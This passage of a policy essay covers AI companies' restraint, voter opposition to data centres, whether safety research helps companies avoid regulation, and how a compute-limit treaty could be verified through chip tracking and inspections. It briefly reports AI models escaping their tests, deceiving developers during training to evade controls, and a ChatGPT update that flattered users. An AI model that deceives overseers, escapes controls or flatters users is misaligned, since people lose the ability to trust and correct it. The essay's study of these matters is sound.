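Selling shares to the public may make restraint harder still. Anthropic did so on 19 November 2026, in the largest such sale on record. Yet the company's share price rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to Ortutay. One day's rise is weak evidence that investors will tolerate a short delay, since other news may have pushed up the price.

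Some people would take frontier AI away from private companies altogether. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed making one international institution the only developer of advanced AI, while its member countries enforced a moratorium on everyone else. The institution would not have to race commercial rivals, so it could wait for safety research. No government has taken up the plan. A monopoly on the most powerful AI would also attract anyone who wanted to seize power, and the paper proposes sharing control among the member countries to reduce that danger.

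Public ownership by one country would not remove the pressure to race. The Soviet state owned Biopreparat and built the largest known biological weapons programme. Barnett and Scher rate a US national project as worse than the light-touch policy on the risks of both war and lock-in. A more modest form of public ownership already exists in Apertus, a language model that Swiss universities released in 2025 and that anyone can inspect and use. It gives people an alternative to commercial models, but it doesn't stop companies from building more powerful ones.

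### Pressure from voters

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centres on nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

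Training and running frontier models takes enormous data centres, so a town that refuses one is, in a small way, declining to build AI. But the voters' main complaints were about electricity bills, water and air pollution. A company that offered cleaner power and lower bills might win voters over without making its AI any safer. It could also build elsewhere, just as a contract that one company refuses can go to another. The votes would slow AI only if so many places refused that suitable sites became scarce.

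AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of American adults held that opinion, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. A poll for Transformer found that voters want the next president to support a slowdown.

Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about jobs or schools rather than extinction, and may not accept higher prices or a weaker military position to slow it down. Some of the people Grace argued with in 2022 feared that restriction would have to be imposed on an unwilling public, but polls of this kind show that it would not. Politicians have also noticed the public's concern. Voter anger about AI helped shape the 2026 midterm elections, and the three federal proposals followed within months of a summer in which AI models repeatedly escaped from their tests.

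### In force, voluntary or on paper

The table sorts the options by their status in December 2026 and shows what each could do about superintelligence.

| Option | Status | Effect on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Can keep a model off the European market |
| California's law on frontier AI | In force | Requires disclosure but does not block models |
| Local limits on data centres | Binding where voters passed them | May slow construction in some places |
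| Oversight by a foundation or trust | In place at OpenAI and Anthropic | Depends on whether directors use their power |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Adds audits but sets no limit on capability |
| Anthropic's delays and waiting period | Voluntary | Slow one company for weeks |
| Altman and Brockman's shared limits | On paper | Could hold back every company that agreed to them |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | On paper | Would let the US government block dangerous models |
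| International halt or public monopoly | On paper | Would stop private development if countries enforced it |

None of the measures in force would prevent an American company from training a superintelligence and keeping it for its own use if the company filed the required documents.

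## Does technical safety research help AI companies avoid regulation?

Casper and other critics worry that alignment research does harm by making powerful AI look acceptable or by speeding its arrival. Companies could offer safety work in place of binding rules, or lawmakers could treat it as a reason to wait (deflection). Companies could also fund and hire so many researchers that they largely decide what counts as a safety problem (agenda-setting). Finally, safety methods could make AI more useful, so companies sell more of it and build the next model sooner (acceleration).

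### Safety work in place of law

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) makes the most direct case that companies use safety techniques to deflect regulation. It borrows an idea from law professor Tim Wu, who argued in 2003 that programmers can design software to reduce the burden of obeying the law, as the makers of file-sharing networks did with copyright. For example, when the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google recommended privacy-protecting techniques and noted that using them would make it hard to provide the direct access to training data that the draft required.

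Yew and Judge's most important example is evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. The leading companies have promised to add particular safeguards if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability in these tests. Yew and Judge think the companies describe the tests as rigorous enough to support these promises but too new for governments to write into law. In their view, more research then makes the promises look more scientific while legislation is delayed. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn vegetation under control so that a wildfire has no fuel. They credit the term to Casper.

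Yew and Judge do not say that the tests are useless or that the researchers are insincere. The same experiment can protect the public and help a lobbyist, so the quality of the research cannot show whether a company is using it to deflect regulation. The company's behaviour is better evidence. A company that wants safety should support laws that require its safety practices, publish results that embarrass it, and accept that outsiders may sometimes overrule it. It will offer the practices as a substitute for law, and object when a legislature tries to require them, if its aim is to avoid regulation.

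California's SB 1047 tested this in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had similar voluntary plans.

OpenAI (2024) opposed California's AI safety bill in a letter to its author, Senator Scott Wiener, and said it supported federal regulation. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, according to ThePrint, and Meta said the bill would make California a worse place to develop AI. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that the industry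 had persuaded the federal government to follow the industry's expertise, and that much of the industry then fought even a narrow bill as hard as it could.

Anthropic first asked for changes that weakened the bill, including removing a new regulatory agency and most powers to act before harm had happened. Legislators accepted many of these changes. Anthropic (2024) then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although it was not certain.

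Yew and Judge use this letter as an example of a company citing the newness of safety science to argue against regulation. Anthropic did call that newness a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early, but it also called it a reason to push companies to invest in the science, and counted this among the bill's benefits. Anthropic also pointed out that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about a voluntary safety plan. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

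Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mainly required large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed in September 2025. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The federal agreements were voluntary, so this request was close to a clear case of deflection. OpenAI and Meta both spoke well of SB 53 after Newsom signed it.

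New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the amended law and also asked for a federal one.

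Meanwhile, parts of the industry were trying to get state AI laws overridden. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed giving companies relief from state rules if they voluntarily gave the federal government access to their models. Google also asked for federal law to take precedence. House Republicans then passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with support from lobbyists for Google and Meta. Amodei argued against the ban in The New York Times, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A year later Congress had still not overridden those laws.

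| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Overriding state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weakened it, then cautiously favoured it | Endorsed it | Criticised an early version, supported the final one | Opposed the ten-year ban |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Wanted other safety agreements to count as compliance | Supported the final version | Asked for it |
| Google | Raised concerns | Did not endorse it | Did not endorse it | Asked for it |
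| Meta | Raised concerns | Praised it after it passed | Did not endorse it | Lobbied for it |

Companies and their investors have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It raised about $125 million in 2025, mostly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. It wants a single, light national standard and spent heavily against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress in 2026. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own super PACs for state elections. By contrast, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

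In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from liability for catastrophic harm, as long as they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it. Under such a law, publishing safety reports would reduce a company's legal exposure.

The federal government has favoured voluntary arrangements too. Techdirt quotes an Axios report that the White House would let companies voluntarily submit new models for review up to 30 days before release, and did not plan to publish its evaluation framework. Companies can also withdraw voluntary promises. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might relax some of its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to train a more capable model only if it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards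 would be adequate.

So deflection does happen, and OpenAI's requests in 2025 are the clearest examples. But most of the industry's arguments against these laws had little to do with alignment research. Companies said that state rules would slow innovation, drive away talent or help China.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weak evidence of sincerity, because the law mostly required things Anthropic was already doing. A former congressional staff member interviewed by Wei, Ezell and colleagues for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* said that a large company may want its existing practices written into law so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. A company would give stronger evidence by helping to pass a law that let somebody else block its next model. Amodei now says he wants such a law, but no company has yet been subject to one in the United States.

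### Who decides what the problem is

A company does not need to oppose a law if it can influence which dangers the law covers. Pi complained that AI companies fund much of the research on AI safety, and people had made the same complaint about AI ethics several years earlier.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies with tobacco companies. In the 1950s, as evidence linking smoking to cancer grew, the tobacco industry set up a council to fund independent research on smoking and health. By 1986 the council had spent more than $130 million and funded nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Most of the money went to research unrelated to the effects of smoking. The council's staff, who were often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive, and looked for projects that might link lung cancer to something else, such as keeping pet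 birds.

To see how far technology companies had a similar opportunity, Abdalla and Abdalla searched the published CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They could establish the funding sources of 149 professors, and 77 of these (52%) had received money directly from the companies. So had 19 of the 33 professors (58%) who had published on the ethics of AI. Including past jobs and support during graduate study, 32 of those 33 had some financial connection to the companies.

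These numbers show how common the connections were, but not that they changed anyone's conclusions. The funding of about a third of the ethics researchers was unknown, the four universities are unusually rich and well connected, and a single award at any time in a career was enough to count. Of the professors who worked on AI of any kind and whose funding was known, 58% had received company money, the same proportion as among those who wrote about ethics. The companies were therefore funding AI researchers in general, and there is no sign that they singled out potential critics.

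Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money can influence research even when companies don't intend to manipulate anyone, because researchers who need grants learn which questions attract them. They do not claim that the companies had such an intention. Historians know what tobacco executives intended because lawsuits forced the industry to release its internal documents, and nothing comparable exists for AI. Abdalla and Abdalla also report that Google once dismissed critical research on the grounds that a rival, Oracle, had funded the group behind it. Google evidently accepts that funding can distort research, at least when the money comes from another company.

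In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups who had watched the policy process. They showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI in the United States. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct lobbying in 13 and influence over academics in 10.

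Some answers describe solutionism quite closely. The former congressional staff member said companies like to argue "in the technical weeds" because they know far more than legislators about how their systems work. A British policy expert said this turns a political question, in which many groups have a stake, into a specialist one. Interviewees also worried that voluntary plans such as Anthropic's would set the agenda for regulation. This happened with SB 1047 and SB 53, which both required companies to write plans much like the ones they already had.

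Yet most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, meaning bent it against the public interest. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it had. Their sample was small and not random, and it excluded people who worked for companies that develop general-purpose AI. Showing people a list also makes them more likely to mention what is on it. And the interviews predate the fights over SB 1047 and pre-emption, so some interviewees might answer differently today.

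*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is newer and covers more cases. It identifies 249 examples, from 100 news articles, of ways companies or governments could weaken oversight. Attempts to shape public debate and expert knowledge were among the most common, along with evading existing laws. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that it harms the national interest. The study has a similar limitation to the earlier evidence, since Birhane and colleagues say it is descriptive and does not measure how much capture has occurred. Still, if companies relied mainly on safety research to avoid regulation, appeals to that research would probably be among the most common arguments.

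Companies may also have more influence over which risks get attention than over what researchers conclude about them. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that the dominance of a few technology companies affects how policymakers understand AI safety and leads them to overlook addiction to AI and the loss of human skills. A company that sells a chatbot has an obvious reason to prefer research on biological weapons to research on whether people use chatbots too much, which could hurt its sales more. But this does not explain why companies would encourage research on losing control of AI, since that research suggests that their main product may be too dangerous to build.

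Some people suspect that AI companies want regulation that keeps out smaller rivals. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public have to ask the dominant companies for expertise, and those companies can then shape the rules to suit themselves. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed were more worried about weak rules than excessive ones. One economist thought keeping out rivals was beside the point, because training a model could cost a billion dollars and few newcomers could afford to compete anyway.

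### When safety research makes a better product

The best evidence for acceleration is the history of training on human feedback. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a goal that is hard to write down as a formula. They showed people pairs of short video clips of the robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. They trained a second model to predict these choices, and trained the robot to do what that model scored highly. The robot learned from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

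OpenAI later applied the method to language models. A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. OpenAI paid people to write good answers and rank several of the model's own, then trained the model to produce the kind they preferred. In early 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The extra training used about 2% as much computing power as GPT-3's original training. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, used much the same method.

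Alignment research helped turn an awkward research tool into ChatGPT, one of the fastest-growing products in history, and its success brought money and competitors into the field. In *The Artificiality of Alignment*, Dai describes the method, which teaches a chatbot to give answers people like, as "almost exactly tailored to build better products", and compares it to the focus groups long used in marketing. Dai does not want the research to stop, but doubts that it will prevent extinction. Nielsen goes further and argues that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

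Christiano answered this criticism in 2023. He thought his work had made less difference than it seemed, because companies would soon have found other ways to make chatbots useful, such as training them on examples of good answers. He also thought researchers had to try the simple method to find out where it fails. Both points are plausible, but the first is impossible to check. The method did little harm if it only brought ChatGPT forward by a few months, but if it set off the race between companies a few years early, the harm may have been larger than the benefit of all the alignment research that followed.

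Usefulness is also an advantage, because companies are much more likely to adopt a safety method that customers want. The same training that makes a model helpful can teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Companies might never use a method that made models safer but much less useful unless a law required it.

A company can describe any improvement as safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tried to measure how often this is possible. For each of 26 chat models, it combined the results of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single score for general ability, then checked whether the more capable models also did better on safety tests. A correlation of 1 means that a safety test ranks the models in the same order as general ability does, 0 means no relationship, and a negative number means that more capable models tend to do worse.

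| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral rules | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives the sort of answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 |
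| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology section | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ordinary tests of ability had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests mostly measured general ability. A company could improve its score on those tests by training a larger model and then announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues say Google DeepMind presented results from part of a bias test as a measure of safety, although that part had a correlation of 0.77 with general ability.

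They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety test should report how closely its scores correlate with models' general ability, and that researchers should concentrate on problems that larger models will not solve by themselves. This is good advice, but the results come from comparing different models, so they do not show that any particular alignment technique makes a model more capable. A high correlation also does not mean that a problem is unimportant. More capable models may really hold fewer misconceptions, for example, in which case that problem needs less attention from safety researchers.

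Later events have supported the distinction. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and it thought this had weakened the signals that limited flattery. Training the model to please people made it less safe, which is consistent with the negative correlation for sycophancy. Researchers have also built more tests of whether a model deceives or sabotages the people it works for, and more capable models do not reliably do better on these.

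Of the three mechanisms, acceleration has the clearest example, since training on human feedback made AI more useful. But this is an argument against only some alignment research. Methods for detecting whether a model is deceptive or testing whether it can help make a weapon add little to the model's appeal, and the results may give a company a reason to delay releasing it.

### Research that made regulation possible

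Lawmakers have relied on the findings of safety research to regulate AI companies, which they would rarely have done if the research mainly protected companies from regulation. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should govern frontier AI. In their 2025 report, they cited growing evidence, much of it from the companies' own safety teams, that models could deceive their developers during training. Wiener drew on the report when he wrote SB 53. The law requires developers to report when a model deceives them to escape their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Legislators could hardly have written this rule before researchers had shown that models sometimes behave this way. The European code of practice also requires companies to run the kind of tests that safety researchers developed.

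Many safety researchers have campaigned for laws that their employers opposed. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter urging Newsom to approve SB 1047. Two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, criticised the company's opposition to the bill in a separate letter. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, where Ren and several colleagues did the work on safetywashing, co-sponsored the bill.

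The following year, Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, wrote publicly that the company's subpoena of Encode, a small group that campaigned for SB 53, did not seem great. He acknowledged that saying so might endanger his career. The subpoena demanded Encode's communications about the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Elon Musk, who was suing the company, was behind its critics.

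Employees' letters have not always succeeded, and a company may tolerate dissent because it improves its reputation. In *AI Safety*, Deepak P. (2024) warns that talk of safety can make harmful AI look respectable, and employing outspoken safety researchers could have the same effect. But a company whose only aim was to avoid regulation would be unwise to hire people who keep producing evidence that regulation is needed.

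### The same worry about cooling the planet

Climate scientists have argued for decades about a similar danger with solar geoengineering. This would cool the earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying tiny particles into the upper atmosphere. It would not remove carbon dioxide, and temperatures would rise quickly if the spraying suddenly stopped. Many scientists long avoided the subject because they feared even research on it would weaken support for cutting emissions. Economists call this moral hazard, by analogy with people who take more risks once they are insured.

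The fear had some basis. In 2008 Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the US House of Representatives, promoted geoengineering as a cheap response to global warming "instead of penalizing ordinary Americans". But experiments on the public have mostly not found the effect. Christine Merk and colleagues told some of their more than 650 participants in Germany about spraying particles, then let all of them spend money on carbon offsets. Those who had learned about the technology spent more. Perhaps the idea frightened them and made climate change seem more serious.

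Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues, however, found that Americans who read about removing carbon dioxide from the air became somewhat less supportive of policies to cut emissions, because climate change then seemed less threatening. Carbon removal sounds more like a cure than spraying particles does, so the effect may depend on how complete and harmless a technical fix appears.

Talbot Andrews and colleagues tested what happens when leaders expect moral hazard. Groups played a game in which they had to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player acted as the policymaker and decided whether to use geoengineering, while the rest acted as citizens and decided how much to contribute to cutting emissions. The citizens kept contributing even when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to stop and therefore often refused to use it, which left everyone worse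 off.

If AI is similar, refusing to do alignment research for fear of making people complacent could be a serious mistake. Hearing that machines might deceive their makers may alarm the public more than it reassures them, and after years of well-publicised safety research, most Americans still think AI is developing too fast. An announcement that alignment had been solved would be more likely to make people complacent, because it would suggest that the risk was gone.

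The experiments are much weaker evidence about companies. Participants had nothing to gain from exaggerating what geoengineering could do, whereas an AI company may save a lot of money if legislators believe its voluntary safeguards are good enough. Researchers could test this more directly by showing legislators or their staff the same bill with and without a description of the companies' safety research, and comparing how many would vote for it.

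## What technical tools does restricting AI require?

A government that wants to limit AI has to define what it forbids, measure it, check whether people obey, and stop those who don't. Each step depends partly on engineering. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues call this kind of work "technical AI governance", and their paper *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists many things that regulators need and nobody yet knows how to provide.

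The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in 2025 includes definitions, deadlines and inspection rules. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and make up its Executive Council, at least at first. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and update the rules. Scher and colleagues believed these measures would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if countries adopted them at once, but saw no political will to adopt them.

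### Turning superintelligence into a number

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test a model against that definition. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They limit training compute instead:

- **Below 10²² operations,** anyone may train a model without permission.
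- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴,** a developer must submit its code and data beforehand, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in person.
- **Above 10²⁴,** training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- **For models that already exist,** further training above 10²³ is illegal, to prevent large improvements to copies that people have already downloaded.

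The 10²⁴ limit is a hundredth of California's threshold, and developers had already exceeded it many times by 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4×10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training is dangerous. Earlier arms control treaties also set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made navies scrap dozens of large warships.

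Some details in the draft are meant to close loopholes. A developer could use less precise arithmetic to get more out of each chip, so the draft's counting rule covers low-precision operations. Approved training may use only methods on a list kept by the Technical Body. If a developer exceeds the limits without permission, the coalition will assume the developer is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent.

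### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Training with 10²⁶ operations takes so much hardware that it is hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can theoretically perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but 4×10¹⁴ is more realistic in practice. At that rate, one chip would complete about 3.5×10²¹ operations in 100 days, so reaching 10²⁶ in that time would take roughly 29,000 chips. An H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home (Scher, 2025, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*), so a data centre with that many chips would use as much as a town.

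Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train a model of a given capability. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Scher and colleagues had assumed a threefold yearly gain, based on earlier research. The table shows how many chips a developer would need to train, in 100 days, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today.

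| Years from now | Threefold gains each year | Sixfold gains each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 9,600 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 800 |
| 3 | 1,070 | 134 |
| 4 | 360 | 22 |

If training became six times more efficient each year, it would need only about 134 chips after three years. Those chips use as much electricity as a large block of flats, and the training would take less than half of the draft's 10²⁴ FLOP limit. A little over a year later, 16 chips would be enough, and the draft lets people keep that many outside monitored facilities.

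These projections could be wrong in either direction. Progress may slow once researchers have found the easiest improvements, and a halt would probably slow it further by depriving them of chips for experiments. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary computation about sevenfold.

The draft lets the head of the Technical Body lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The draft's main answer to algorithmic progress is to restrict research. Countries would control or ban work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways to train a model across many small, scattered clusters. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues regret restricting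 research, but argue that if governments limit only computing power, AI will keep improving through better algorithms.

Forbidden research is much harder to check for than forbidden data centres, because a researcher can develop an idea at home and memorise it. The draft suggests interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. The top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier development, so governments could plausibly keep track of the most important people. They could also offer them other work, as an international centre did in the 1990s when it paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. Still, Scher describes verifying the research ban as one of the plan's weak points, and states can hide a great deal, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons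 programme, Biopreparat.

### What this does to laws that use 10²⁶

Existing laws have already run into the same problem. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. The figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

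California's threshold of 10²⁶ therefore misses some of the world's most capable models. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold has some duties under the law, but it does not have to publish the required safety information when it releases a model below the threshold. Anthropic publishes this information anyway, but an equally efficient company could legally withhold it.

The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ is better placed for now, and the European Commission can also apply the stricter rules to equally capable models below it. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that most of these laws assume AI advances through ever larger pretraining, just as companies were turning to other methods.

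Legislators could lower the threshold regularly. To keep up with sixfold annual gains, California would have to reduce it from 10²⁶ to about 1.7×10²⁵ after one year and 2.8×10²⁴ after two. A threshold that low would also cover many older, weaker models that developers trained inefficiently, so the law would need another criterion, such as test performance or company size. California's law requires a state agency to review its definitions every year from 2027, but changing them would require the legislature to act on the agency's advice.

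The consequences for a treaty are less clear. backslashN called Kaplan's disclosure very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and guessed that one took 3×10²⁶ and that the newest methods could reproduce it with about 10²⁶. If so, matching the best released models would still require tens of thousands of chips for 100 days. Another commenter concluded that secret projects are easier than people had thought, so a pause cannot last as long. This seems the most reasonable reading, because inspectors could still find a frontier project today but would have fewer years before it became small enough to hide.

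### Finding the chips

The draft would give countries 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into facilities open to inspection. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, even if used efficiently.

Each country would also submit a register of its clusters, with serial numbers where possible, and update it every 90 days. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

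Governments could start on this with sales records, compulsory reporting and ordinary police work. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips from its size and electricity use. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect serious difficulty below 100. A project with 134 chips would be close to the limit of what anyone could find from outside.

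New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Scher estimates that about three factories produce nearly all the main processors. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factories, much as American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's former missile factories after 1987. China's growing chip industry would need the same inspections.

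A chip can also help inspectors verify its location. An inspector's server sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the key from the chip. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built location software that customers could choose to install. This is useful to a company worried about theft, but a treaty would need software that a hostile owner could not disable.

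### Checking what the chips are doing

The draft would let companies keep serving customers with existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish running a model from training one. With current methods, chips that are training a model together exchange far more data than chips that are running one. Inspectors could look for this pattern in network traffic, electricity use and heat. They could also replace fast connections between groups of, say, 64 chips with slow ones, which would make large-scale training very inefficient. But this would stop working if researchers learned to train models with much less communication between chips, which is one reason the draft restricts that research.

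*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check the computation used to train a model. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would keep records of how it trained the model, and would have to account for any snapshot an inspector found. The inspector could then repeat a small part of the training to see whether the results matched the records.

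Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 29,000 of them for illegal training. A random sample of nine has a better than 95% chance of including at least one chip used illegally. If the illegal project needs only 134 chips, the sample has to include about 2,200 for the same chance. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a project needs, so they make a secret project harder to find even inside a declared data centre.

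Shavit's method relies on chips that record their work accurately even when the owner is a government trying to tamper with them. Today's chips are not secure enough. A 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues, cited by Scher and colleagues, is that good protection against such an owner would take two to five years to develop. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress by late 2025. Until the protection exists, they want inspectors on site, and they want chips switched off wherever nobody can verify how they are used.

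On-site monitoring is the most familiar part of the plan. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. In the United States, the government bases two inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. The draft would also let countries request short-notice "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites and would give whistleblowers confidential ways to report violations. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments also offer whistleblowers money and asylum. Vladimir Pasechnik's defection shows that an insider can be valuable but may come forward late.

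| Method | What it can reveal | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and sales records | Who owns the chips | Ordinary record-keeping, but no international register |
| Monitoring at chip factories | How many new chips exist | Tried with missiles, not with AI chips |
| Timed, signed replies | Roughly where a chip is | Early, optional products |
| Satellites and electricity records | Where large data centres are | Available now |
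| Traffic monitoring and slow connections | Whether chips are training a model together | Research |
| Snapshots and repeated calculations | How a developer trained a model | Research |
| Tamper-resistant reporting by chips | What each chip is doing | Research, with serious security problems |
| Inspectors and cameras | What is happening inside a facility | Routine for nuclear sites, but no AI treaty provides for them |
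| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Some national and state protection, but no treaty channel |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They described six largely independent approaches, based on features built into chips, devices attached to chips, and people. Many of the technologies were unbuilt or untested. Using several approaches helps because a cheater has to evade all of them. If three methods each had an even chance of missing a project, and their failures were independent, all three would miss it only one time in eight.

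One assumption in the draft has become less plausible. Scher and colleagues thought controlling training was enough because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable of contributing much to superintelligence by themselves. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was reporting fast progress in abilities that help with AI research. Inspectors might therefore have to know what existing models are being used for, as well as whether anyone is training new ones. The same model on the same chips could be helping a student or designing its successor. Companies already scan conversations for signs of misuse, but inspectors could not rely on a government that wanted to cheat to report its own violations.

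### Measuring ability instead of computing power

If computing power is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do, regulators could measure the model directly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests perplexity as a common yardstick. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (usually a word or part of a word) in a text. If *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss, is the average of −log *p* over a large body of text. A lower value means better prediction. Perplexity itself is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

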